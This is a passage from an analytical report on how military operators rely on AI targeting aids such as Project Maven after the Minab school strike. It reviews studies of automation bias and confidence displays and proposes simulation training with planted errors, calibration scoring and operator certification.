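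It could still have prevented the strike. With the strike threshold of 0.95 from the earlier example, entries would become too uncertain to act on after just over five years. The score would then work as an expiry date, and a plain expiry date would be easier to understand. To single out the school, the software would need evidence distinguishing it from other old entries, such as a current photograph or the business listing.

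A missing warning can mislead staff if they assume Maven checks for outdated entries when it does not. Suppose they believe it flags 90% of outdated entries and wrongly flags 10% of current ones. If a seven-year-old entry has no flag, they can lower their estimate that it is wrong from 6.8% to about 0.8%. But if Maven runs no such check, the chance is still 6.8%, more than eight times their estimate.

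### The case for more automated checking

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the current system, and that an internet search might have been enough to catch it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. On this view, Minab was a database and staffing failure, and the military had too little automation for checking targets.

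*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series of such mistakes that includes the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, two years before Project Maven began. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for these roles in 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. According to ProPublica, Trump officials in 2025 stalled a Pentagon plan to avoid civilian deaths. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, includes staffing cuts among the causes that investigators found.

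The workload of an automated check looks manageable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites are really schools or clinics, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. It would flag 108 sites, 9 of them correctly, and miss one school or clinic. Checking the flagged sites at ten minutes each would take 18 hours, which is reasonable for a list that the military has compiled over decades.

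But according to Bloomberg's sources, some staff already thought the software was doing something like this. The argument shows that a cross-check would have been worth building, but not whether staff would have relied on it too much. The analyst's note also suggests a simpler remedy than AI. A person had found the change in 2019, and a link between two databases could have passed that finding on.

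Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies current tasks can speed up these errors. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. By November, Palantir had begun to emphasise civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). If the Pentagon buys a tool that checks for outdated entries, the contract should specify which databases it searches and who is responsible for the result, because staff may otherwise again rely on a check that nobody has agreed to perform.

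## How people respond to a machine's stated confidence

Some Central Command staff reportedly assumed that a target's record was sound if Maven gave no warning. Most decision aids give users an explicit output to interpret, such as a label, a score or a list of reasons. Psychologists began studying how people respond to such outputs long before machine learning became common, but they have mostly tested students, on tasks where nobody could get hurt.

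Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a standard source on the subject, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. One soldier may distrust an app and follow it anyway because there is no time for anything else, while another trusts it and still looks through binoculars. Reliance is appropriate if people follow the aid when it is more likely to be right than they are, and otherwise use their own judgement. (If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the point at which they should follow it shifts, as it did in the example of the three men on the trail.)

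Much of the research on trust in AI measures only what people say about their trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 experiments published between 2023 and mid-2025, 24 of which measured trust only by asking participants about it. A high rating on a questionnaire doesn't show whether the person accepted the machine's wrong answers.

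### Measuring reliance in 200 cases

Suppose an aid labels 200 vehicles as hostile or not hostile, and an operator accepts or rejects each label. The aid is right in 160 cases.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Aid wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

There are only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong one always produces the right one. This gives four measures:

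agreement = (150 + 24) / 200 = 87%

team accuracy = (150 + 16) / 200 = 83%

over-reliance = 24 / 40 = 60%

under-reliance = 10 / 160 = about 6%

The first two figures alone make the team look successful because they don't show that, when the aid was wrong, the operator accepted its answer more than half the time. The operator corrected 16 of the aid's mistakes but changed 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of six cases over the aid alone.

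That gain still took some skill, because an operator who rejected 26 labels at random would catch only about five of the 40 wrong ones on average, and team accuracy would be about 72%. An operator who accepted everything would have an over-reliance rate of 100% and a team accuracy of 80%, only three percentage points below the operator in the table. Team accuracy is therefore a poor guide to over-reliance when the aid is usually right.

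The table also lacks the operator's accuracy without the aid. If operators working alone get 85% right, the aid has made them worse. The 24 wrong labels may not all reflect carelessness. If fog hid the vehicle from the operator as well, accepting the label could have been the best available choice. Researchers can separate these cases by asking for the operator's own answer before showing the aid's.

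### Telling users how reliable an aid is

In the best-known military experiments, the combat identification aid uses a device on the soldier's rifle to send a laser signal to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. The aid identifies the target as friendly if the transponder replies and otherwise reports "unknown", in which case the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade with a broken transponder.

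In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people used a simulated version of this aid to decide whether to shoot. The researchers varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy, and told half of the participants the true figure. Those who were told relied on the aid more appropriately. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of the Canadian defence project behind the work, explains that participants struggled to estimate the figure themselves.

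The researchers measured reliance by how much visual evidence a participant needed before shooting. Let L be how many times likelier the figure's appearance is if it is an enemy than if it isn't. With C and M again standing for the harm from a wrongful shot and from a miss, shooting is the better choice if

L × (odds that "unknown" means an enemy) > C / M

Suppose the two harms are equal. If two in three "unknown" figures are enemies, the odds are 2 to 1 and the participant should shoot when L is above 0.5. If four in five are enemies, the odds are 4 to 1, so weaker evidence is enough and the threshold falls to 0.25. A participant who keeps the same threshold in both conditions is ignoring the aid, and one who shifts it too far is relying on the aid too much.

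This measure depends on how bad the researchers assume each kind of error to be. A soldier who thinks that killing a comrade is 19 times as bad as missing an enemy should wait until L is above 4.75 in the second condition before shooting. If the two errors were treated as equally bad, that soldier would seem to rely on the aid too little. Real soldiers might well weigh the errors differently from laboratory participants, so the finding that disclosure helped is more likely to apply to them than any particular threshold.

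In *Beyond identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying an aid's reliability. Some participants saw a pie chart and others a mesh pattern that degraded as reliability fell. The researchers either built the display into the signal that identified the target or put it elsewhere on the screen. Bryant reports that participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display was built in, and that the mesh pattern made them better at telling friends from enemies. The built-in display plausibly helped because people can't overlook reliability information when it is part of the signal they are already reading.

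Disclosure did less in a study of sonar operators' work. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university, nearly all of them young students, to find mines in images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine, which the researchers had inserted digitally. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine and was right on 83% of images. The researchers changed its response bias, meaning its readiness to raise an alarm, while holding its ability to tell mines from rocks constant. They calculated both properties from the hit rate (the share of mines flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of mine-free images flagged):

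sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. In the cautious setting, the aid flagged 78% of mines and 12% of mine-free images, so its sensitivity was about 2 and its bias about +0.2. In the eager setting, it flagged 90% of mines and 24% of mine-free images, so its sensitivity was again about 2 but its bias was about −0.3.

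When the aid began reporting mines more readily, participants who didn't know about the change did too, although mines were no more common. Participants told the false-alarm rate kept their own standard for reporting a mine nearly constant and trusted the aid more, but they didn't become significantly better at finding mines. The aid helped nobody much. After some practice, participants got 84% right without it, 81% when it reported mines less readily and 82% when it reported them more readily.

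Knocton and colleagues caution that experienced sonar operators would spot the aid's errors faster than these novices did. Far fewer of the images that operators see at sea would also contain mines. At the eager setting, about 79% of the aid's alarms in the experiment were right, but only about 4% would be if one image in 100 contained a mine. Operators who hear that many false alarms often start to ignore alarms altogether (the cry-wolf effect), so the main danger at sea might be under-reliance.

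Sometimes knowing about a flaw doesn't help because the user can't correct for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested an aid that shows the positions of friendly troops. A 10-second delay in its data sharply reduced its benefit, whether or not users knew about the delay. A soldier who knows about the delay still has to guess where friendly troops have moved in that time.

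### Why studies of likelihood displays disagree

Some experiments have found that telling people how likely an aid is to be right improves their decisions, and others have found no effect. One reason is that researchers have given participants different kinds of probability and called all of them reliability.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested this with 60 university students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, which stood in for flying a group of drones, and also had to report any person who appeared in the drones' photographs. An aid called out "Danger" when it detected somebody. To check the photographs, students had to leave the flying screen, which lowered their flying score. There was a person to find in 30% of the trials. The researchers gave each of three groups a different description of the same aid. These are the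 results for its less reliable version:

| What the group knew | Figures | Silent trials left unchecked | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often an alarm or a silence is right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| How often the aid is right overall | 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
| How many threats it catches, and how many safe scenes it passes | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 |

The first group could act on its figures directly. When the aid was silent, there was a 92% chance that the photographs were empty, so it made sense to keep flying. The third group would have needed to combine its figures with the base rate, as in the earlier supply-road example, but nobody had given them the base rate. The groups' trust ratings didn't differ significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

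The ideal share of silent trials to leave unchecked was probably close to 100%, rather than the 92% that Du and colleagues use. All the silent trials look alike from the flying screen, so if checking one isn't worthwhile, checking the others generally isn't either. The groups rank in the same order under either standard.

This distinction accounts for several of the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues told participants what an "unknown" response meant, and it helped. In a 2004 study by Bagheri and Jamieson, participants learned roughly what share of faults the automation would catch, with no sign of a benefit. The mine hunters also learned this less useful kind of rate, which may be why they became steadier without becoming more accurate. The distinction doesn't explain a 2017 sonar experiment, also cited by Du and colleagues, in which rings on the display showed the chance that a target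 was present but participants got no better at telling targets from noise.

It also matters whether the number describes the aid in general or the case on the screen. If the aid with 160 right answers is equally reliable on all 200 vehicles, knowing that it is right 80% of the time doesn't help an operator choose which labels to reject. But its scores might instead divide the vehicles into 100 on which it is right 95% of the time and 100 on which it is right 65% of the time. An operator who is right 75% of the time on the second group could then accept the aid's labels for the first group and judge the second alone. Together they would get 95 + 75 = 170 right, or 85%, which is more than either would get alone.

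McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a wrong response. These were trained pilots doing a task close to their own job, so the result is better evidence about military aircrew than most of the student experiments, though the pilots were in no physical danger.

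Case-by-case scores help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used its softmax score as its confidence. The other used a second network trained to predict whether a label was right, and its scores separated right labels from wrong ones much more clearly. Low confidence in either classifier triggered a request for help, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to step in. With the better self-assessment, trust rose by about 40% and team performance by about 5%.

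The experiment had only two rounds of eight people, recruited at the researchers' own company laboratory, and used pictures of everyday things such as birds and ships. Participants saw the percentage score only after the team had submitted its answer, so the request for help, not the score, helped them decide.

### Numbers, words, colours and frequencies

Few experiments have tested display formats on soldiers. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The figure always had a box around it, and in some trials a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the estimated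 chance that it was an enemy. The researchers expected the dots to work best, because people tend to understand "3 in 10" more easily than "30%".

Neither display had a clear effect on the overall error rate, but the displays seem to have changed which errors soldiers made about distant figures in unmixed camouflage. For these figures, 18% of soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong when they saw only the box, compared with 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. These estimates are rough because there were so few soldiers. The plausible range for the box alone is 6% to 34%.

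The researchers interpret the result as a loss of the caution that soldiers are trained to use to avoid firing on their own side. The simulated estimate became more accurate as the figure approached, so soldiers apparently gave it the most weight when the figure was far away and the estimate was least accurate. They also had the most trouble seeing the figure at that distance, so relying on the display may have been reasonable. A display that makes soldiers more willing to identify somebody as an enemy is still a serious matter, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

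Some evidence supports expressing a machine's confidence in words. Du and colleagues summarise experiments with graded alarms, in which "warning" indicates a more probable threat than "caution". People generally trusted and followed the alarms more when they indicated a more probable threat. But a word needs a defined probability range, like those in ICD 203, for two operators to interpret it the same way.

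The evidence on colour is more limited. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people rated how intuitively different visual effects conveyed uncertainty. Fuzziness ranked first, the lightness or darkness of a colour third, and transparency last of six. These ratings are opinions, and a soldier might perform worse with a fuzzy symbol that is hard to see. Warmsley and colleagues coloured their scores from red to green for every participant, so their results can't show what effect the colour had.

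A frequency is easy to read, and it also has to be stated for a particular population. "Of the last 100 alarms on this road, 32 were right" gives the operator both the population and the number, and takes the base rate into account. None of these experiments compared a number, a word, a colour and a frequency on the same military task, so an army choosing between them would need to run that test itself.

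### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people follow an aid when they know almost nothing about its reliability. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and repeated it online with 423 American adults. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile.

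The robot described itself as fallible, but it didn't process the pictures at all. It contradicted half of the answers whether or not they were right. It gave no confidence score, and participants never learned which answers were correct.

When the robot disagreed, students changed their identification 58% of the time and online participants 67% of the time. On those trials, accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to 54% for final answers among students, and from 65% to 41% among online participants. The paper rounds these losses of 18 and 24 percentage points to about 20%. People almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed, so the loss over all trials was roughly half as large.

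The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their decisions in 68% of cases when a human-like robot disagreed, and in 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Most military aids look more like the plain machine than the human-like robot.

It is less clear that the participants were foolish. Suppose the robot had been a good aid, right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of a student who was right 72% of the time. The chance that the aid is right when the two disagree would be

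(0.80 × 0.28) / (0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72) = about 61%

Holbrook and colleagues have good evidence that people will give an unproven machine the benefit of the doubt even when the simulated stakes are high. Their experiment doesn't show that people would continue to do so after learning that its advice was random. Changing their answers would have been sensible if the robot had been a good aid, and participants could hardly have discovered that it was worse than that. A good aid would have disagreed with them about four or five times in 12 trials, and the random one did so six times.

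The paper stresses that the task doesn't resemble real military identification and that researchers should repeat the work with trained personnel. Analysts can replay video and ask colleagues, while these participants had only a fading memory. But analysts may have used an aid for months and found it right nearly every time, which would make them less likely to question its next mistake. The 20% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much a military aid would harm accuracy.

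### Self-confidence and explanations

In Holbrook's study, students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. Students were also less confident when their first answer was wrong. Their confidence was therefore some indication of whether they were right, and a team could use it by following whichever member, person or machine, has the better-founded confidence.

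An operator's self-confidence may not be independent of the confidence that a decision aid displays. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li et al., 2025) reported that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed, and that the effect could last after they stopped using the AI. An operator who has spent a shift looking at scores of 0.95 may therefore feel surer of all their decisions, including those that the aid leaves to them. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right reduced the effect, but on operations such feedback may take weeks or never come.

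Explanations of an aid's reasons do not always help an operator judge its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In a 2023 study using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

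The difference probably depends on what the explanation lets a person check. A heat map over a blurred vehicle shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but the operator still has to identify the vehicle. A note that the label is based on a 26-month-old record gives the operator something specific to look up. Recent work also favours showing people the basis of advice over commenting on their trust in it. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), greater transparency helped participants use an aid's advice correctly, while feedback on how well their trust matched its performance made no difference.

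### Who shows automation bias, and when

One possible cause of over-reliance is automation bias, in which people follow a machine instead of checking other information. Holbrook's participants had nothing else to check, so their behaviour is clear evidence of over-reliance on random advice but weaker evidence of automation bias. The mine hunters could always study the sonar image, so automation bias is a more likely explanation for why those who didn't know about the aid's new setting changed their judgements in line with it. Knocton and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

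The bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, such as a false "tank" label (an error of commission), or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The 200-case table can capture errors of omission only if the test includes vehicles that the aid left unmarked.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. But expertise in the task and knowledge of AI may have different effects. A sonar operator who knows what rocks look like can catch an aid's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn studied knowledge of AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to using it. Those with a little knowledge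 showed the most automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make some of them rely on it too much.

There is better evidence that workload makes people check automation too little than that time pressure does. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Yet Du's students, who had two tasks at once, checked the photographs too often, partly because they found the flying task boring. Operators who can choose between tasks may neglect the one that bores them, which on a long shift could easily be the checking.

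Time pressure is a plausible cause, since checking takes time. But the experiments with Gardony's soldiers, Du's students and Warmsley's volunteers each set one pace for all participants, so they don't measure how much worse people do with ten seconds instead of a minute. That is the most important comparison for a planner who has 14 seconds per strike.

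## Training operators in simulation

In a simulator, trainers can give an operator ten seconds to assess one vehicle and a minute to assess the next, and measure how performance differs. Operators can make mistakes without harming anyone. Because trainers know the right answer to every case, they can also give prompt feedback, which operators rarely get in real operations.

### What an operator must learn

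Operators need to know what a score means, but not how to build a neural network. An instructor can test this by asking, "Of 100 vehicles on this road that score 0.81 for tank, how many are tanks?" A trainee who answers "81" without asking whether anyone has checked the scores on a similar road doesn't understand what the score means.

The operator must also know where this aid fails. The vehicle labeller might fail in haze, at the edges of woods, or on decoys and vehicles that aren't on its list.

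An operator reading a trace record under pressure needs to know where to look first, because ten seconds is enough to check the age of the image and the number of independent sources, but not much else. As the Minab case suggests, the operator also needs to know that an empty field may mean only that the software didn't search the right database.

Operators then have to choose what to do. Another look is worthwhile if it could change the decision and there is time. Overriding the aid makes sense when the operator has evidence that the aid lacked, such as a patrol's report that the tank is made of plywood. Sometimes the operator should stop using the aid. If its labels are normally wrong 2% of the time, three or more errors in the first 20 labels would happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 shifts. An operator who checks those labels and finds three errors should suspect that conditions have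 changed, and report it.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, adds that these people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs, even when the AI confidently offers to make them. For example, the vehicle operator may confirm that an object is a tank, but the commander decides whether to attack it.

### A vehicle exercise, step by step

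Suppose trainers prepare 200 short drone clips of a training range where a separate team has recorded the position of every vehicle. A marker in each clip shows one spot on the ground, and the trainee judges the claim "There is a battle tank at this spot now." Trainers use the team's records to determine whether the claim is true.

The aid is right in 160 cases, half of which show tanks. The trainers have planted errors in the other 40:

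| Planted error | Cases | What the aid shows | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable decoy | 10 | Tank, 0.98 | No tracks on the ground behind it |
| Blurred lorry | 10 | Tank, 0.60 | Poor image quality; another pass by the drone |
| Tank under a net | 10 | No box | Part of the gun barrel is visible |
| Tank that has left | 10 | Tank, 0.98 | The aid's image is three hours old |

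Half of the planted errors have high scores, in some cases based on stale inputs, because a trainee who met only low-scoring errors might conclude that high scores are always safe. The score for the tank that has left may be reasonable for the old image, and only the image's age shows that the label no longer applies.

For each case, the trainee first watches the clip without the aid and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The aid's answer then appears with a short trace record, and the trainee estimates the probability again. Finally, the trainee accepts the answer, rejects it, requests another pass by the drone or hands the case to an analyst. Another pass provides a sharper clip but takes 30 seconds from later cases, so the trainee can't request one every time. After the aid's answer appears, the trainee has ten seconds in a random half of the cases, which includes five errors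 of each kind, and a minute in the other half.

Trainers score both probabilities with the Brier rule, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. An answer given a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An answer given 0.6 scores 0.16 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. A trainee who is right 60% of the time therefore averages 0.33 per case by always claiming 0.9, and 0.24 by always claiming 0.6. Always claiming 0.5 would score 0.25, which is also better than the overconfident trainee's 0.33.

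The debrief starts from the difference between the two estimates. These are results for an invented trainee:

| | Cases | Average cost before advice | Average cost after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 160 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Aid wrong | 40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| All cases | 200 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The advice helped this trainee overall, but it more than doubled the cost when the aid was wrong, which is a sign of over-reliance. A trainee who ignored the aid would have a cost of 0.20 in every row. That trainee would avoid being misled by the aid's errors but would also miss the benefit of its 160 right answers, which is under-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* concludes that tests must measure both whether people catch an AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. If a test measured only error-catching, a trainee who rejected all 200 answers would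 get full marks.

The instructor can then separate the results by how long the trainee had to decide. If the 0.45 is an average of 0.30 of errors accepted with a minute and 0.60 with ten seconds, the trainee can often spot the errors but needs more time. More lessons about decoys may not help much, and the commander may have to give the operator fewer alerts. The instructor also replays the clip for each error the trainee accepted and points out what would have revealed it.

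### Why planted errors can teach too much distrust

The exercise contains far more errors than a good aid would make. At an error rate of 2%, 200 trials would contain about four errors, and nearly a quarter of trainees would see two or fewer. If the four kinds of error were equally common, more than a third of trainees would never see a decoy. Four errors are also too few to measure over-reliance. If a trainee accepts two of the four, the true rate at which they accept errors could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. If they accept 20 of 40, the range narrows to 34–66%.

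Planting errors in 20% of the cases gives each trainee 40 chances to practise spotting them, but it also rewards trainees for ignoring the aid whenever they disagree with it, which is a mistake outside the exercise. Suppose a trainee working alone is right 85% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the aid's. When the two disagree in the exercise, the aid is right only 41% of the time, so the trainee does better by ignoring it. The real aid is wrong in only 2% of cases and is right in 90% of disagreements. A trainee who still ignores it will be right 85% of the time, instead of the 98% they would achieve by accepting all its answers.

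The planted errors also distort the meaning of the score. If the aid gives 0.98 to the 80 real tanks it finds, and to the ten decoys and the ten tanks that have left, trainees will see that detections scored 0.98 are correct only 80% of the time.

Trainers can correct both impressions with a second block of cases in which errors occur at the realistic rate. They should tell trainees that the error rate has changed and how common tanks are in each block. They should also stop asking trainees for a probability before the advice appears, because nobody will ask for one on operations, and committing to an answer probably makes people look harder. The new block will contain too few errors to measure over-reliance again, but its roughly 196 correct pieces of advice are enough to show whether a trainee now rejects good advice.

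It is unclear how long the realistic block should be. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment with 88 engineering students in which trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one early failure. Recovery from 40 planted errors could take much longer. But the students who had seen the failure kept checking 97% of the information they needed, even as their trust returned. Trainers want the realistic block to have the same effect, so that operators trust the aid and still check it.

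### Practice with an aid that fails

The best evidence for planting errors comes from this experiment and two earlier ones in Berlin. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges.

Manzey and colleagues cite a 24-person experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly. However, about a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

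In the 2012 experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The number of correct diagnoses in between, 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

Six of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had not opened all the gauges they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen, even though a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check. In the vehicle exercise, trainers should therefore pause some cases just after the decision and ask questions such as how old the image was.

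Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied whether experience of one kind of failure protects people against another in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They warned all their participants, also engineering students, that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of this group overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had received only the warning. The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, so those who had only been warned seem to have learned from the first miss what they had not learned from the warning.

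But training with missed alarms did not protect students against a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters followed one, with little difference between the groups. This is a good reason to include hidden tanks as well as false labels in the vehicle exercise. The study had usable data from only 23 participants, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 18% and 80% is too large to dismiss.

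Parasuraman and Manzey's review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results conflict with that conclusion less than they seem to, because in the 2012 experiment early experience of a failure cut the share of students who followed wrong advice from about 20% to 5% but did not eliminate the problem.

### Teaching people to judge their own certainty

Calibration matters for operators as well as for aids. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) found that a person's ability and calibration together determine how much they gain from AI assistance.

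*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 serving military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Those estimates had an average Brier score of about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%". Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. However, the questions were about world affairs, and the officials answered them quickly and without an AI aid.

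The officials also tended to believe false statements. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 points for statements they gave a 90% chance. In the vehicle exercise, trainers could word half of the claims in the negative, such as "There is no tank at this spot", to see whether a trainee tends to agree with whatever is on the screen.

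Longer courses can also reduce overconfidence, but they may do so by making people less confident about everything. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. When the analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population, the ranges were too narrow before the course and better afterwards. On true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. The study had no control group, but its results suggest that a course should not be judged by a single type of question. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports a modest improvement among business students who forecast American football results after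 less than half an hour of training.

The type of feedback probably matters. Kelly and Mandel describe mixed evidence for telling people only which answers were right, and somewhat better evidence for comparing their stated confidence with their results over many answers. The vehicle debrief should therefore include a reliability diagram of the trainee's own estimates. The Brier rule gives trainees a reason to report their uncertainty honestly, but a list of penalties doesn't show them whether the answers they gave with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

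*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study from November, tested another method. 300 novices estimated the chance that pictured white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with the correct answers, then saw predictions from a neural network that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without the network. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of which were close to 0 or 1, and a third saw labels without probabilities.

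Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell by about a third. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The participants seem to have copied the network's general level of caution without learning which cells were hard to judge.

Operators have to learn what the real scores mean, and lowering the scores they see in training, as this result might suggest, could mislead them. Someone who trains with scores of 0.75 on labels that are right 95% of the time may later misread a real 0.75. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version. Trainers could use cautious scores in a separate lesson about the trainee's own judgement, but the participants took the test in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last until the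 next day.

Few trials have involved serving personnel. The defence-college officials and many of the Canadian analysts were national security professionals, but neither study gave them advice from a machine. The experiments in which an aid failed during training used mostly students. None of this work shows whether soldiers rely on a machine-learning aid more appropriately after training. Teaching them how the aid works may not be enough. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which people came to understand their robot partner better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

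### Certifying operators and supporting them in their units

Armed forces publish little about how they qualify people to use systems like Maven. Eichler and Thompson wrote in War on the Rocks that, in their experience across the US government, users might receive a highly technical guide but spent little time learning how the software worked. More encouragingly, the four defence colleges made the probability survey part of their core courses and gave participants individual feedback on their biases.

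CSET proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role, and that units using decision aids undergo regular certification, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Suppose candidates may accept no more than 20% of the aid's errors. On a test with 40 planted errors, a candidate who normally accepts 10% of errors will almost always pass, and one who normally accepts 30% will pass about one time in nine. On a realistic test with four errors, the first candidate will fail about a third of the time, and the second will pass about a quarter of the time. A certificate based on a few realistic cases would therefore be of little value. The examination would also need to limit how many of the aid's correct answers a candidate may reject.

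Operators' certificates should also expire when the aid changes. An operator who has learned that version 3.2 mistakes lorries for tanks in haze may look for the wrong errors in version 3.3. If new models arrive every few months, units will need a short refresher exercise focused on cases where the two versions disagree.

Eichler and Thompson propose attaching "application translators" to units. These would be officers or non-commissioned officers who know computer science and statistics and can fix problems, teach colleagues and pass colleagues' complaints to developers. Eichler and Thompson compare the role to that of the maintainers whom pilots can consult about an aircraft, and to that of the coaches who help hedge-fund managers review their decisions during winning and losing streaks. Reviewing good periods is useful for operators too, because a lucky run can hide over-reliance on the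 aid.

CSET recommends a different specialist, a Responsible AI officer, who would document incidents and report them to a higher authority, much as safety officers report accidents. Trainers could base new planted errors on these incidents, making the errors more realistic than invented ones. A small unit might give both jobs to one person, but someone whose main task is to keep an aid running may be reluctant to report that the unit should stop using it.

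### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Armed forces distinguish three types of simulation. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment against a pretend enemy, for example by flying a drone over actual tanks on a range. In a virtual simulation, real people use simulated equipment, such as a console that displays computer-generated drone video. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated, although staff officers may give orders to the simulated units. The vehicle exercise combines live footage with a virtual console.

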